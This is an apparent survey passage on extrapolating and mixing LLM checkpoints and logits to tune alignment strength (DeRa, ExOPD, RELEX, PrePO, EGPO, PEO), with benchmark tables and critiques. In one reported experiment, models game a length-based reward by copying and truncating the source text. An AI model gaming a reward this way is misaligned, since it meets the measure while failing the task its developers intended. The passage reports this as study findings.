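In their main test, Liu and colleagues trained models from scratch at several penalties and compared each with the mixture meant to approximate it. They fine-tuned T5-Large, an older Google model, to summarise Reddit posts, then trained it against a reward model with a penalty of β = 0.1. The mixtures ran from λ = 0.5 to λ = 10, corresponding to penalties from 0.2 down to 0.01. PaLM 2, a larger Google model, judged summaries of 1,000 posts.

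For λ below 1, the mixtures consistently behaved much like the retrained models, and the clearest practical success came from interpolating Zephyr 7B. Liu and colleagues tried values of λ from 0 to 2 on MT-Bench. The released model, at λ = 1, scored about as well as any mixture, but λ = 0.5 came close. They then retrained Zephyr with the penalty corresponding to λ = 0.5. The retrained model scored 7.23 on MT-Bench, against 7.37 for the released model. Its accuracy on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K was 30.0 per cent, against 12.7 for the released model and 36.5 for the supervised fine-tuned model. The original preference training had been stronger than the chat benchmark required and had greatly reduced accuracy in mathematics. Using the mixtures, the researchers found a better setting without a series of training runs.

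Results for λ above 1 are more mixed. In the summarisation test, mixtures with λ above 1 beat the original model, as judged by PaLM 2, and so did the models retrained with weaker penalties. The original penalty had evidently been too strong. But when Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment with DPO, also at β = 0.1, mixtures with λ below 1 did better. A developer therefore can't tell from β alone whether to interpolate or extrapolate.

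The DeRa paper's main text reports that mixtures and retrained models agreed closely even at λ = 10. An appendix compares how often each model assigns a higher average log-probability per token to the summary that people preferred. On this measure, the gap between mixtures and retrained models widens as λ rises, and the appendix concludes that the approximation fails above λ = 1. Both findings could be true, because two models can write summaries that a judge prefers equally often while assigning quite different probabilities to the same text. DeRa may then be useful for finding a good penalty above λ = 1 even if it doesn't reproduce the policy that training with that penalty would give.

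Two smaller experiments show that the mixtures also reproduce the retrained models' flaws. One experiment gave a reward of 0 to summaries with a length between 40 and 50, and −1 to all others. The mixtures and the retrained models produced summaries of similar length, and both earned more reward as λ rose, but PaLM 2 rated the summaries of both as increasingly poor. A model can earn the full reward by copying the source text and cutting it off at the right length.

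In the other experiment, PaLM 2 had to rewrite arguments for and against a proposal as prose without adding anything. In the published example, about student debt, the output of the mixture close to the reference model (λ = 0.011) included a made-up point about low-income borrowers. At λ = 2, the output was fluent and faithful to the arguments. At λ = 5, the output repeated the arguments word for word, with stray characters between them.

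### Alignment control inside one model

Three later methods avoid keeping two complete models. In *Adding Alignment Control to Language Models*, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (March 2025) put both policies into a single network that still lets the user choose λ. They copy the model's first layer, place the copy in front of the original, and set part of the copy to zero so that it initially passes its input through unchanged. They then train only this new layer with DPO.

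When the model answers a prompt, it processes the text along two paths, one with the new layer and one without. Both use the same upper layers. Each path produces its own logits, which the model mixes using λ, as in DeRa. In Llama 3.1 8B, the new layer makes up about 2 per cent of the parameters, so the weights need little more memory than an ordinary model's. The second path still requires extra computation and doubles the cache of intermediate results for the text so far.

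Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned four pretrained models on conversations, then trained the new layer on UltraFeedback. Three months later, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Realignment of Language Models*, published the same results beside those of DeRa, which they applied to fully DPO-trained versions of the four models. These are win rates, in per cent, on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, with Qwen2.5 72B as the judge:

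| Model | Added layer, λ = 0 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 | λ = 1.5 | λ = 2 | Full DPO | DeRa, λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 2.8 | 7.0 | 14.8 | 16.3 | 15.3 | 15.6 | 9.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2.0 | 6.9 | 11.0 | 17.3 | 21.8 | 11.6 | 19.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 8.3 | 30.5 | 45.1 | 50.8 | 50.3 | 45.5 | 58.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.6 | 14.0 | 24.4 | 29.8 | 34.3 | 26.2 | 36.3 |

At λ = 1, training a single layer worked almost as well as training the whole model. Raising λ to 1.5 improved all four models, but raising it to 2 further improved only the two Llama models. DeRa at λ = 2 did best for the two larger models but made the smallest one clearly worse than it was after DPO.

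The gains on single requests came with losses on follow-up questions and maths problems. For Qwen2.5 7B, the MT-Bench score on opening questions rose from 8.21 at λ = 1 to 8.51 at λ = 2, while the score on follow-up questions fell from 6.70 to 5.58. In one example, the model solved a puzzle about five parked cars, but when asked to list the colours of the cars, it gave a general list of popular car colours. The model's accuracy on GSM8K also fell, from 82.2 per cent at λ = 0 to 72.7 at λ = 1 and 65.5 at λ = 2.

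Zhu and colleagues attribute the trouble with follow-up questions to UltraFeedback, which contains only single exchanges. Their comparison suggests that the data can't be the whole explanation, because full DPO on the same data scored 7.80 on follow-up questions, and DeRa at λ = 2 raised this to 8.28. Confining preference training to one layer may be part of the cause.

The user can also work around the problem by changing λ between questions. With λ = 2 for the opening question and λ = 0.3 for the follow-up, the second score was 7.71. A single set of extrapolated weights can't do this because it fixes λ for the whole conversation.

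*Flexible Realignment* also uses the added layer to adjust how long a model reasons before answering. At λ = 0 the model is DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which writes out long chains of reasoning, and at λ = 1 it is a version that Zhu and colleagues trained on short solutions. Most of the change between them happens within a small part of the range. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, raising λ from 0 to 0.5 shortened the average answer from 3,667 to 2,291 tokens and lowered accuracy only from 87.8 to 86.4 per cent. At λ = 0.75, the average answer was 480 tokens and accuracy was 70.9 per cent.

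They also tried λ = −0.25, a rare test of extrapolation in the reverse direction, away from short answers and past the original model. Accuracy rose by 3.3 points on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, by 7.5 on the 2025 competition and by 1.2 on MATH-500. Each AIME has only 30 problems, so the larger gains are uncertain. The average answer got longer on AIME 2024 and MATH-500 but shorter on AIME 2025.

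### Training one model to copy the mixture

The main method in *Flexible Realignment*, from June 2025, produces an ordinary model that takes no extra computation to run, but changing λ requires another training run. The method uses *distillation*, in which a student model learns to reproduce a teacher model's probabilities. The teacher is the DeRa mixture at a chosen λ. The student starts as a copy of the reference model and learns to match the mixture's probabilities for each token in a set of existing texts. Both original models are needed only during training.

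Zhu and colleagues used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B as the reference model. The later checkpoint was DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview, which its developers had trained from the reference model with 3,800 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. DeepScaleR was more accurate and produced shorter reasoning. Each distillation took 200 steps of 16 examples each.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 | Reduction in tokens |
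|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model (λ = 0) | 30.0 | 19.6 | 80.2 | – |
| Distilled, λ = 0.5 | 38.3 | 28.8 | 83.7 | 17% |
| DeepScaleR (λ = 1) | 37.5 | 30.4 | 85.2 | 34% |
| Distilled, λ = 1.5 | 41.3 | 30.8 | 85.2 | 37% |
| Distilled, λ = 2 | 37.5 | 28.3 | 85.0 | 42% |
| Distilled, λ = 5 | 31.3 | 27.5 | 84.0 | 48% |
| Distilled, λ = 10 | 29.6 | 25.0 | 81.6 | 51% |
| λ = 2, repeated once | 29.2 | 25.0 | 81.4 | 55% |
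| λ = 2, repeated twice | 14.6 | 15.4 | 75.9 | 60% |

Training had made the model more accurate and its answers shorter, and extrapolation continued both changes up to λ = 1.5. Beyond that, answers kept getting shorter but accuracy fell. Changing λ could not adjust accuracy and length independently. Some of the early gain in accuracy may also have come from more answers fitting within the limit of 16,384 tokens. The reference model averaged about 12,600 tokens per answer on AIME 2024, so it probably hit the limit on some problems.

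The last two rows come from an iterated version of the method. The first round extrapolates from the reference model (A) through DeepScaleR (B), and distillation at λ = 2 produces a model C that lies beyond B. The next round extrapolates from A through C to produce D, and the one after that from A through D to produce E. If distillation were perfect, D would correspond to λ = 4 on the original line and E to λ = 8. But D reasoned more briefly than the model distilled directly at λ = 10, and E was much less accurate than that model. Distillation errors probably build up from round to round.

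According to the paper's abstract, the method cuts token use by 54.63 per cent without any loss of performance. That is approximately true when D is compared with the reference model, which it beats on two tests and narrowly trails on the third. But D scores more than eight points lower than DeepScaleR on AIME 2024. Zhu and colleagues present realignment partly as a way to meet "evolving user needs", but no round of the iterated method uses new feedback, so repeating it only moves the model further in the direction of DeepScaleR's original training.

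### On-policy distillation with reward extrapolation

A student model trained only on fixed texts doesn't learn to recover from its own mistakes. In *on-policy distillation*, the student writes its own answers, and the teacher model's probabilities supply a training signal for every token. Ordinarily, the student stops improving once it matches the teacher. *Learning beyond Teacher* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduced ExOPD, an extension of this method that gives the student a training target beyond the teacher.

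They begin by rewriting the usual objective. For any reference model, matching the teacher is the same as maximising

expected log(π_teacher/π_ref) − KL(π_student ‖ π_ref)

This has the form of preference training, with the log-ratio as the reward and a penalty of 1. ExOPD multiplies the reward by λ. The best student then satisfies log π = λ log π_teacher + (1 − λ) log π_ref, up to a constant, which is the same mixture as DeRa's. *GFD-OPD* (2026), a paper on diffusion models, also describes ExOPD as ordinary on-policy distillation with this mixture as the teacher.

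*Reinforcing What the Student Has Learned* (2026) gives the signal for each token in a convenient form:

log(p_teacher/p_student) + (λ − 1) log(p_teacher/p_ref)

When the student matches the teacher, the first part becomes zero and only the second remains. In the three-token example, with λ = 1.25, a student that already had the teacher's probabilities would still receive +0.05 for choosing A and −0.17 for choosing C, so its probabilities would keep changing. In practice, Yang and colleagues judge each token only by its immediate signal and ignore its effect on later tokens. This simplifies training, but the same shortcut makes DeRa's token-by-token mixture approximate.

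The teachers were two copies of Qwen3 4B, a model released in 2025, one trained on mathematics and the other on coding by reinforcement learning without a KL penalty. The original Qwen3 4B served as both the student and the reference model. The student is trained on the implicit reward, which reflects whatever changed between Qwen3 4B and its teacher. Setting λ above 1 does not literally weaken the original penalty, since there was none.

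For λ between 0 and 1, the student's accuracy and answer length were between those of the original model and the teacher. The student beat the teacher at λ = 1.25, but λ = 1.5 sometimes made training unstable and lowered the scores. The following averages, in per cent, cover four mathematics competitions and three coding tests. In the last two columns, one student learns from both teachers, and ExPO extrapolates the average of the teachers' weights.

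| Method | Mathematics, one teacher | Coding, one teacher | Mathematics, both teachers | Coding, both teachers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original student | 15.4 | 52.4 | 15.4 | 52.4 |
| Specialist teacher | 46.0 | 61.2 | 46.0 | 61.2 |
| ExPO | 45.8 | 61.0 | 45.0 | 62.6 |
| Ordinary on-policy distillation | 46.5 | 60.8 | 46.4 | 60.6 |
| ExOPD, λ = 1.25 | 48.0 | 62.1 | 47.7 | 62.0 |

ExOPD did best in every column except the last, where ExPO did slightly better without any further training. Yang and colleagues chose λ = 1.25 from the single-teacher results on these same tests, so those gains may be slightly overstated. They kept the value fixed in later experiments.

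To check whether the mathematics teacher had just been trained too briefly, they trained it for another 100 steps. Its average rose by 0.9 points, less than half of what ExOPD added in 50 steps of distillation. But when they trained new teachers for 1,200 steps, the mathematics teacher reached 51.9, well above the 48.0 that ExOPD had achieved from the weaker one. ExOPD then added only 0.3 points in mathematics, although it still added 1.2 in coding. As with ExPO on finished chat models, extrapolation helped less when the models were already well trained.

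The student and the teacher can also differ in size. With a 30-billion-parameter teacher, a 1.7-billion-parameter student averaged 25.4 on mathematics under ExOPD, compared with 23.1 under ordinary distillation, and a 4-billion-parameter student averaged 45.3, compared with 42.6. The reference model in these runs was the untrained student, so the log-ratio reflected both the teacher's training and the difference in size between the models. In a separate experiment with a 4-billion-parameter teacher, using the teacher's earlier checkpoint as the reference model improved the results further. This requires access to that checkpoint, which outsiders often lack, and additional compute to run it.

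Yang and colleagues attribute the instability at λ = 1.5 to a few tokens with extremely large log-ratios. Suppose the reference model gives a token a probability of 0.0001 and the teacher gives it 0.001. Both models would rarely choose it, but the mixture multiplies its weight by ten for every unit of λ. Before normalisation, the weight is 0.01 at λ = 2 and 0.1 at λ = 3. Some such ratios reflect a bias in the models rather than a real improvement. *REOPD* (2026) addresses this by varying the amount of extrapolation with the reliability of the signal, instead of multiplying every log-ratio by the same amount. It reports results competitive with those of a fixed λ, without tuning λ for each task.

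In Yang and colleagues' comparison, only ExOPD produced a single model that outperformed both its specialist teachers on every test. But those tests have fixed correct answers, so they don't show whether λ = 1.25 would work well with a reward learned from people's judgements.

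## How far beyond the last checkpoint does the direction hold?

With ExPO and ExOPD, a developer finds out by trial how far to extrapolate. A developer can also test how far a direction holds by extrapolating from the early part of a training run and comparing the forecast with the run's later checkpoints. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 do this for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks each answer, for example by running code against tests. Because correct answers don't change, these studies test whether training is predictable but not whether changes in users' preferences are.

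Most of the runs use the algorithm group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model writes several answers to each problem, and the program gives each one a reward of 1 or 0. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight answers are right, each right answer gets +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Every token in an answer gets the same value, so the signal is accurate for whole answers but very noisy for individual tokens. For example, a right answer earns credit even for missteps that the model corrected along the way.

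### Nearly straight training runs

*Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* measures how closely each weight follows a straight line over the training steps, using R², the share of the weight's variation across checkpoints that the line accounts for. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics, the median weight had an R² of 0.85. Across twelve RLVR runs, covering three training algorithms and models of up to 32 billion parameters, the medians ranged from 0.73 to 0.87.

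The outputs also changed roughly linearly. The researchers took a fixed set of solutions written by the starting model and recorded the log-probability that each later checkpoint gave to every token. Linear fits to these log-probabilities had a median R² between 0.73 and 0.84, and the fit tended to be closest for the tokens that changed most. The log-probabilities of words such as "wait" and "but" rose steadily, while that of "alternatively" fell.

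A supervised fine-tuning run had much lower medians, 0.43 for weights and 0.34 for tokens. That run used different data and a learning rate at least a hundred times higher, so the type of training may not explain the whole gap.

The researchers attribute the straightness to noise cancelling out over many steps. The gradient from a single step has a correlation below 0.03 with the main direction of the run, but over many steps, whatever successful answers have in common accumulates. They also prove that while the model stays close to its starting point, the GRPO gradient stays close to a fixed direction multiplied by √(p/(1 − p)), where p is the share of correct answers. This factor goes from 0.5 to 2 as p rises from 20 to 80 per cent. The theory therefore explains a steady direction better than a steady pace, since it allows the speed to change fourfold.

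One experiment tested the explanation by adding random noise to supervised fine-tuning. The median R² for weights rose from 0.43 to at most 0.58, still well below every RLVR run. Noise probably accounts for part of the effect.

They did not test whether preference training with a learned reward model would look the same. DPO is more like supervised fine-tuning in that it learns from a fixed set of pairs, so its path could be less straight.

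A high R² is also weaker evidence than a successful forecast, because the line is fitted to the whole run, including the steps a forecast would have to predict. Even a weight that moved at random would usually end up some distance from where it started, and a line would fit part of that movement.

### Forecasts from two checkpoints

The simplest forecast extends the line through two checkpoints, saved at steps t₀ and t₁, to a later step t:

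θ(t) = θ(t₀) + λ[θ(t₁) − θ(t₀)], where λ = (t − t₀)/(t₁ − t₀)

Each value of the total strength λ corresponds to a target step in the training run. With checkpoints from steps 0 and 300, accuracy on AIME 2024 rose until the target step reached about 900 (λ = 3), then fell. The direction was therefore useful for about 600 steps past the last checkpoint, twice as many steps as training had covered.

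They attribute the fall to errors in the estimated slope. If noise has moved the later checkpoint slightly off the underlying line, the forecast multiplies that displacement by λ. They advise taking the first checkpoint after 20 to 30 per cent of the available steps, to avoid the unsettled start of training, and the second as late as possible. They still choose λ on validation data, as in ExPO, because the best value differs by task.

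Applying the same formula to logits gives DeRa's token-by-token mixture. The extrapolated model scored higher than ordinary training on all four of the study's benchmarks, averaging 46.7 per cent against 44.8. On LiveCodeBench, the extrapolated model scored 19.8 per cent and ordinary training 17.9, but ordinary training scored between 27 and 29 in another comparison in the same paper, so the coding result deserves some caution.

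An extrapolated model can score higher than the trained model it is meant to predict. The researchers suggest that this happens because late training does damage, for instance through *entropy collapse*, in which the model puts nearly all its probability on a few continuations. Extrapolating from earlier checkpoints would continue the improvement without the damage. If so, the higher score comes from an error in the forecast, since an accurate one would have reproduced the decline.

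### RELEX

A line through two checkpoints takes in whatever noise those two happen to contain. RELEX (short for "reinforcement learning extrapolation"), the method introduced in *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training*, uses every checkpoint from the start of the run. It treats each weight matrix separately:

1. Save the weights after every step of a short initial window, and subtract the starting weights from each copy.
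2. Write each of these changes as one long row of numbers, and stack the rows in order.
3. Apply a singular value decomposition, which breaks the stack into separate directions of movement, and keep only the leading direction, the one that accounts for the most movement.
4. Measure how far the weights had moved along that direction at each step. This distance is the coefficient.
5. Fit a straight line to the coefficients by least squares.
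6. Read off the coefficient at the target step, multiply the direction by it, and add the result to the starting weights.

Suppose a matrix has only two weights and its leading direction is (0.6, 0.8). If the coefficients at steps 25, 50 and 75 are 1.0, 2.1 and 2.9, the fitted line rises by 0.038 per step and reaches 19.1 at step 500. The forecast moves the two weights by 11.5 and 15.3. Each matrix has its own line, so some parts of the network can move proportionally further than others, whereas ExPO multiplies every change by the same number.

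The researchers trained three Qwen models with GRPO for 500 steps on MATH, a set of competition problems. They gave RELEX the first 75 steps, or the first 100 for the largest model, and compared its forecasts with those of other methods that had the same amount of training. One of these was AlphaRL, from *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025), which also follows a single dominant direction but recalculates it at every checkpoint. These are the accuracies on MATH, in per cent:

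| Model | Before RLVR | Full run | RELEX | Two checkpoints, weights | ExPO | AlphaRL | Two checkpoints, logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | 48.2 | 71.5 | 71.6 | 70.4 | 67.7 | 67.3 | 64.9 |
| Qwen3 4B | 64.0 | 85.5 | 85.6 | 82.8 | 82.7 | 80.7 | 79.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 73.9 | 88.5 | 87.4 | 87.2 | 85.5 | 85.0 | 81.8 |

RELEX roughly matched the full run with only 15 to 20 per cent of the training. The main results are slightly optimistic, because the researchers tried windows of 50, 75, 100 and 125 steps, and each model's main result uses the window that did best on MATH at step 500. With the other windows, the two smaller models fell 0.5 to 1.8 points short of the full run, and the largest fell 1.0 to 3.8 points short.

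Logit extrapolation, which beat ordinary training in the earlier study, came last for all three models. This may be because the forecasts here start from a much shorter stretch of training.

The researchers also projected past step 500, where the actual runs had stopped:

| Model | Steps observed | Step 500 | Step 750 | Step 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | 50 | 70.8 | 70.8 | 66.3 |
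| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | 125 | 70.9 | 71.7 | 71.6 |
| Qwen3 4B | 50 | 84.1 | 82.5 | 78.3 |
| Qwen3 4B | 125 | 83.7 | 73.8 | 50.9 |
| Qwen3 8B | 50 | 84.7 | 57.4 | 22.7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 125 | 87.5 | 88.0 | 85.6 |

In the paper's table, all three models had got worse by step 1,000 when the window was 50 steps, and the largest scored far below its level before any training. These results don't support the abstract, which describes "continued improvement" at 10 to 20 times the observed window and gives the example of observing 50 steps and extrapolating to 1,000. Observing more steps prevented the largest model's drop but made Qwen3 4B collapse sooner. The researchers conclude that the right window has to be found separately for each model, so RELEX replaces the search for a coefficient with a search for a window and a target step.

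The predicted weights may differ from the trained weights even when the two models score about the same. For Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B at step 100, the predicted change in the weights had a cosine similarity of 0.72 with the actual change and was 1.26 times as long. By step 500, the similarity had fallen to 0.35 and the predicted change was 2.7 times as long. Multiplying the two step-500 figures gives 0.95, so the predicted change went about the right distance in the direction that training took, but also about two and a half times that distance at right angles to it. This calculation is rough because both figures are averages over many matrices. The extra movement did little harm to MATH scores at step 500, though it may be part of why the model eventually breaks down.

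RELEX therefore predicts a checkpoint's score better than its weights. For mathematics, the score may be all that matters, but a chat model with the right reward score and the wrong weights could still differ from the properly trained one in tone, caution, or anything else the score doesn't measure.

The method is simple because more complex versions gained little or lost accuracy in tests. Keeping five or ten directions instead of one lowered accuracy by about a point at step 500, apparently because the extra directions were mostly noise. Replacing the straight line with a cubic curve cut accuracy to 17.8 per cent at step 200 and almost to zero at step 300. A small neural network did about as well as the line, and slightly better at step 500, but took more work to fit.

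### Training that is harder to predict

*Low-rank Optimization Trajectories Modeling for LLM RLVR Acceleration* disputes how general the straight-line pattern is. The researchers fitted lines to the first ten checkpoints of an RLVR run and used them to predict the leading direction of the weight changes at the next five. Some parameters did not follow the lines, and the paper concludes that linear forecasts miss changes late in training. Its method, NExt, trains a separate predictor on the sequence of changes. NExt updates the model through LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of the full weights, so the different setup may explain part of the disagreement.

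Other kinds of training look much less regular. In *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics*, Wang, Tang and Qi (2026) tested how well the last five updates predict the next five. They studied 30 combinations of image classifiers and training settings, along with the pretraining checkpoints of three small Pythia language models. The large weight matrices were mostly unpredictable as a whole, but they contained small groups of predictable weights, and these groups changed as training went on.

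Biases and normalisation parameters, which make up a tiny part of a network, were easier to predict. In the RLVR runs, however, normalisation layers were the least linear part of the model. The two studies use different measures, but their conflicting results are a reason not to assume that straight paths are a general property of neural networks.

The linearity result also assumes that the training problems come from the same distribution throughout. If that distribution changes, the researchers expect a series of separate straight segments, though they haven't tested this. New feedback that changed what the model was trained on might then start a new line, and checkpoints from before the change would be of little use for predicting its direction.

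### Extrapolation followed by a correction

One way to limit the damage from a bad forecast is to extrapolate a short distance, train briefly, and then extrapolate again in the updated direction. *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* calls this *periodic re-grounding*. In one schedule, the researchers took 20 real training steps and then moved the weights as far as another 100 steps would have taken them at the same average rate. The model passed 38 per cent on AIME 2024 after 180 real steps, while ordinary training needed 1,100, so the paper claims a 6.1-fold speed-up. At a target of 40 per cent, a schedule of 100 real steps and 100 projected ones reduced the number of real steps by a factor of only 1.6.

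*Skip What You Can Predict* (Swapnil, Saha and colleagues, 2026) introduces PrePO, which corrects its forecast after every move. It works within a single batch of answers that the model has already written and the program has already graded. The optimiser first takes two temporary steps on the batch. For each weight, PrePO divides the second movement by the first to see whether the weight is slowing down, then predicts where five steps would lead. It returns to the starting point, moves halfway to the prediction, and calculates a fresh gradient there. PrePO uses that gradient for the real training step and discards the two temporary steps.

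For example, if a weight moves by 1.0 and then by 0.8, the ratio is 0.8 and the next three movements should be 0.64, 0.51 and 0.41. The predicted total for all five movements is 3.36, so PrePO moves the weight by half of that, 1.68, before taking the real step. Repeating the 0.8 movement three times would have predicted a total of 4.2.

The forecasts were good at this range, with a cosine similarity above 0.9 between the predicted and actual movements even ten steps ahead. In the main experiments, PrePO matched ordinary GRPO's best score after 79 to 113 batches, compared with 285 to 392 for GRPO, and in 30 to 47 per cent of the time. It also finished 3.3 to 4.0 points higher on average across six mathematics tests. Two of these are AIME competitions, on which one extra correct answer adds 3.3 points.

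Something besides accurate forecasting may contribute to these gains, because PrePO also needed fewer batches than SFPO, which carries out the intermediate steps that PrePO only predicts.

Even with the correction, extrapolation needed a safeguard. PrePO monitors the entropy of the model's token probabilities and stops extrapolating for the rest of the run if the entropy changes sharply. When Swapnil and colleagues removed this safeguard, average accuracy fell from 38.9 to 31.1 per cent.

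PrePO computes a fresh gradient at the new position, but the objective still uses answers that the model wrote and the program marked before the move. The correction can therefore catch an error about where the optimiser was heading, but it can't detect outdated rewards.

### Asking for preferences again after a trial step

In *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)*, Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025) collect new judgements as part of each update. Their method is for preferences that no single score can represent. Suppose a third of annotators rank three answers A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Then two-thirds prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. The Bradley–Terry model can't fit this cycle, because A would have to score higher than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A.

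EGPO instead looks for a Nash equilibrium, a policy that wins at least half of its comparisons with any other policy. The best direction then depends on what the model currently tends to answer. For example, preferences may form a cycle in which C beats A, B beats C, and A beats B. If the model mostly answers A, an ordinary update moves it towards C, but once it often answers C, B becomes the stronger answer. A method that always follows the latest comparison may keep circling among the three.

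EGPO therefore takes a trial step and asks for preferences again before it commits:

trial step: θ′ = (1 − ηβ)θₜ + ηβθ_ref + ηw(πₜ)

real step: θₜ₊₁ = (1 − ηβ)θₜ + ηβθ_ref + ηw(π′)

In these formulas, θ contains one logit for every possible response, η is the learning rate, and β is the KL penalty. w(π) gives each response's probability of being preferred to one drawn from policy π. Both steps start from θₜ. The only difference is that the real step uses win rates against the trial policy, π′, instead of the current one.

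Zhou and colleagues prove that with exact win rates and a small enough η, the KL divergence from the equilibrium of the KL-penalized game shrinks at least as fast as (1 − ηβ)ᵗ. Noisy judgements don't slow this convergence, but they leave some divergence remaining. The proof assumes that the policy has a separate parameter for each response, which no language model has.

A practical version of EGPO was tested on Gemma 2 2B, with a second copy of Gemma, trained on public preference data, replacing human annotators. The best EGPO checkpoint beat the reference model in 77.4 per cent of comparisons, against 72.8 per cent for online mirror descent, a comparable method without the trial step. In direct comparisons, EGPO won about 57 per cent against online mirror descent and 51 to 53 per cent against another method, magnetic preference optimisation. EGPO also needs two rounds of judgements for each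 update, which adds considerable expense if people supply them.

In EGPO, the policy that each response has to beat changes, but the judge stayed the same throughout, so this experiment doesn't test changing preferences either. Still, a change in people's preferences could enter the calculation at the second round of questions.

In the earlier example, answers went from 175 words to 150, and users are now happy at 150. RELEX would continue to 125 because it uses only past weights. A PrePO-style correction based on last season's judgements would probably not prevent this. Periodic re-grounding would have the model write new answers, but an out-of-date reward model would still score the shorter ones higher. The developer could catch the mistake before committing to the step by showing today's users both the 150-word and 125-word answers.

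Checking whether the direction still holds takes much longer when people judge the outputs than when a program marks mathematics answers. If a developer needs fresh judgements at every step, extrapolation may still save computation, but it no longer saves the work of finding out what users want.

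## Can extrapolation serve users who want different mixtures of qualities?

A single preference direction scales every trained quality together, so it can't give a user a different mixture. DPO has a similar restriction because it assumes a single score for each response. *Tangent Space Fine-Tuning for Directional Preference Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that DPO therefore arrives at only one compromise between the qualities people care about. To offer other compromises, a developer needs a separate model for each quality.

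### A space of models

If all the models start from the same reference model θ₀, every combination has the form

θ = θ₀ + λ₁Δ₁ + λ₂Δ₂ + … + λₙΔₙ

where Δᵢ is the weight change from training for quality i, and λᵢ is its strength. This is task arithmetic applied to preferences. One direction gives a line of models, two give a plane, and each further direction adds a dimension.

Suppose that training for brevity removes 50 words from the average answer and, as a side effect, raises its formality by 2 points on a ten-point scale. Training for formality adds 4 points and leaves the length alone. If the effects add up, a user who wants 50 fewer words and 2 points less formality needs a strength of 1 for brevity and −1 for formality. A user who only wants 50 fewer words needs 1 and −0.5, because the formality direction has to cancel the side effect of the brevity direction. Someone therefore has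 to convert what the user wants into these strengths. A third quality, such as warmth, can't be adjusted unless one of the two directions affects it.

Developers often require the coefficients to be non-negative and to add up to 1. Every permitted model then lies between the trained ones, in their convex hull. This is fairly safe, but it dilutes each quality. With five qualities in equal shares, each direction gets a strength of only 0.2. *Multi-Value Alignment for LLMs via Value Decorrelation and Extrapolation* (2025) drops these requirements and sets only an upper bound on the coefficients. Since some of the resulting models will be bad, the researchers score the candidates on validation data and keep those that are Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other candidate beats them on one quality while at least matching them on the rest.

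*Continuous Language Model Interpolation for Dynamic and Controllable Text Generation* (Kangaslahti and Alvarez-Melis, 2024) was an early attempt to let users pick their own mixture. For each of five qualities (simplicity, formality, politeness, sentiment and humour), they fine-tuned Llama 2 7B twice, towards opposite extremes, for example once on polite text and once on impolite text. The user chooses a position from 0 to 1 between the two models in each pair, and gives each quality a weight, with the weights adding up to 1. The resulting models continued 1,000 story prompts, and a classifier for each quality scored the text.

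For each of the five qualities, moving from one extreme to the other smoothly raised that quality's score and usually had little effect on the other four. However, some models trained for a different quality also scored high on humour or formality, which could disrupt the expected pattern once that other quality's weight exceeded roughly 0.4 to 0.6.

Kangaslahti and Alvarez-Melis also extrapolated each quality by itself. The scores stayed predictable for weights between about −1 and 2. Beyond that range, the scores became erratic and the models got much worse at predicting ordinary text. The researchers used only interpolation for their mixtures and left extrapolating several qualities at once to future work.

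### Helpfulness and harmlessness in PEO

Liu took up that case in PEO (short for "post-training extrapolation optimisation"), which appeared in March 2025 as a technical report marked as work in progress. The method has three phases:

1. Train one model for helpfulness and one for harmlessness, using DPO and the same reference model.
2. Average the two models' weights, in shares w_help and w_harm that add up to 1.
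3. Add a further multiple of each direction, φ_help and φ_harm.

Because the shares add up to 1, the last two phases reduce to choosing one strength per direction:

λ_help = w_help + φ_help and λ_harm = w_harm + φ_harm

Liu trained on BeaverTails, a dataset with separate labels for the helpfulness and harmlessness of each response, and used four base models. The search covered seven ways of averaging and six values of each φ, or up to 252 combinations, which Liu compared on 1,000 held-out BeaverTails instructions. The chosen models then answered five other sets of instructions. A reward model scored helpfulness, and a cost model scored harm, so a lower cost is better. These are the results on AlpacaEval, with helpfulness first and cost second:

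| Base model | Chosen λ_help, λ_harm | Reference model | Helpfulness model | Harmlessness model | Best average of the two | PEO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 7B | 0.5, 1.75 | 0.30, −10.16 | 3.93, −11.18 | 3.11, −11.49 | 3.01, −11.15 | 13.11, −12.37 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.5, 1.75 | 0.54, −10.18 | 3.70, −11.12 | 2.21, −11.24 | 2.83, −11.02 | 12.06, −12.24 |
| Gemma 2B | 0.5, 2.0 | 7.86, −10.04 | 7.72, −10.54 | 7.76, −10.09 | 7.77, −9.99 | 11.70, −11.97 |
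| Mistral 7B | 1.0, 1.75 | 7.66, −9.82 | 6.71, −10.69 | 7.66, −10.42 | 7.39, −10.80 | 8.72, −11.23 |

PEO had the highest helpfulness score in all 20 comparisons (four base models on five test sets) and the lowest cost in 16. Its largest shortfall in cost was on a set of prompts from Anthropic, where PEO's version of Llama 1 had a cost of −12.67 and a model trained by reinforcement learning reached −15.03.

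All four winning settings start from the harmlessness model alone, so the averaging phase contributed nothing to them. The helpfulness direction never goes above a strength of 1, so only the harmlessness direction is extrapolated. This is odd, because the most striking gains are in helpfulness.

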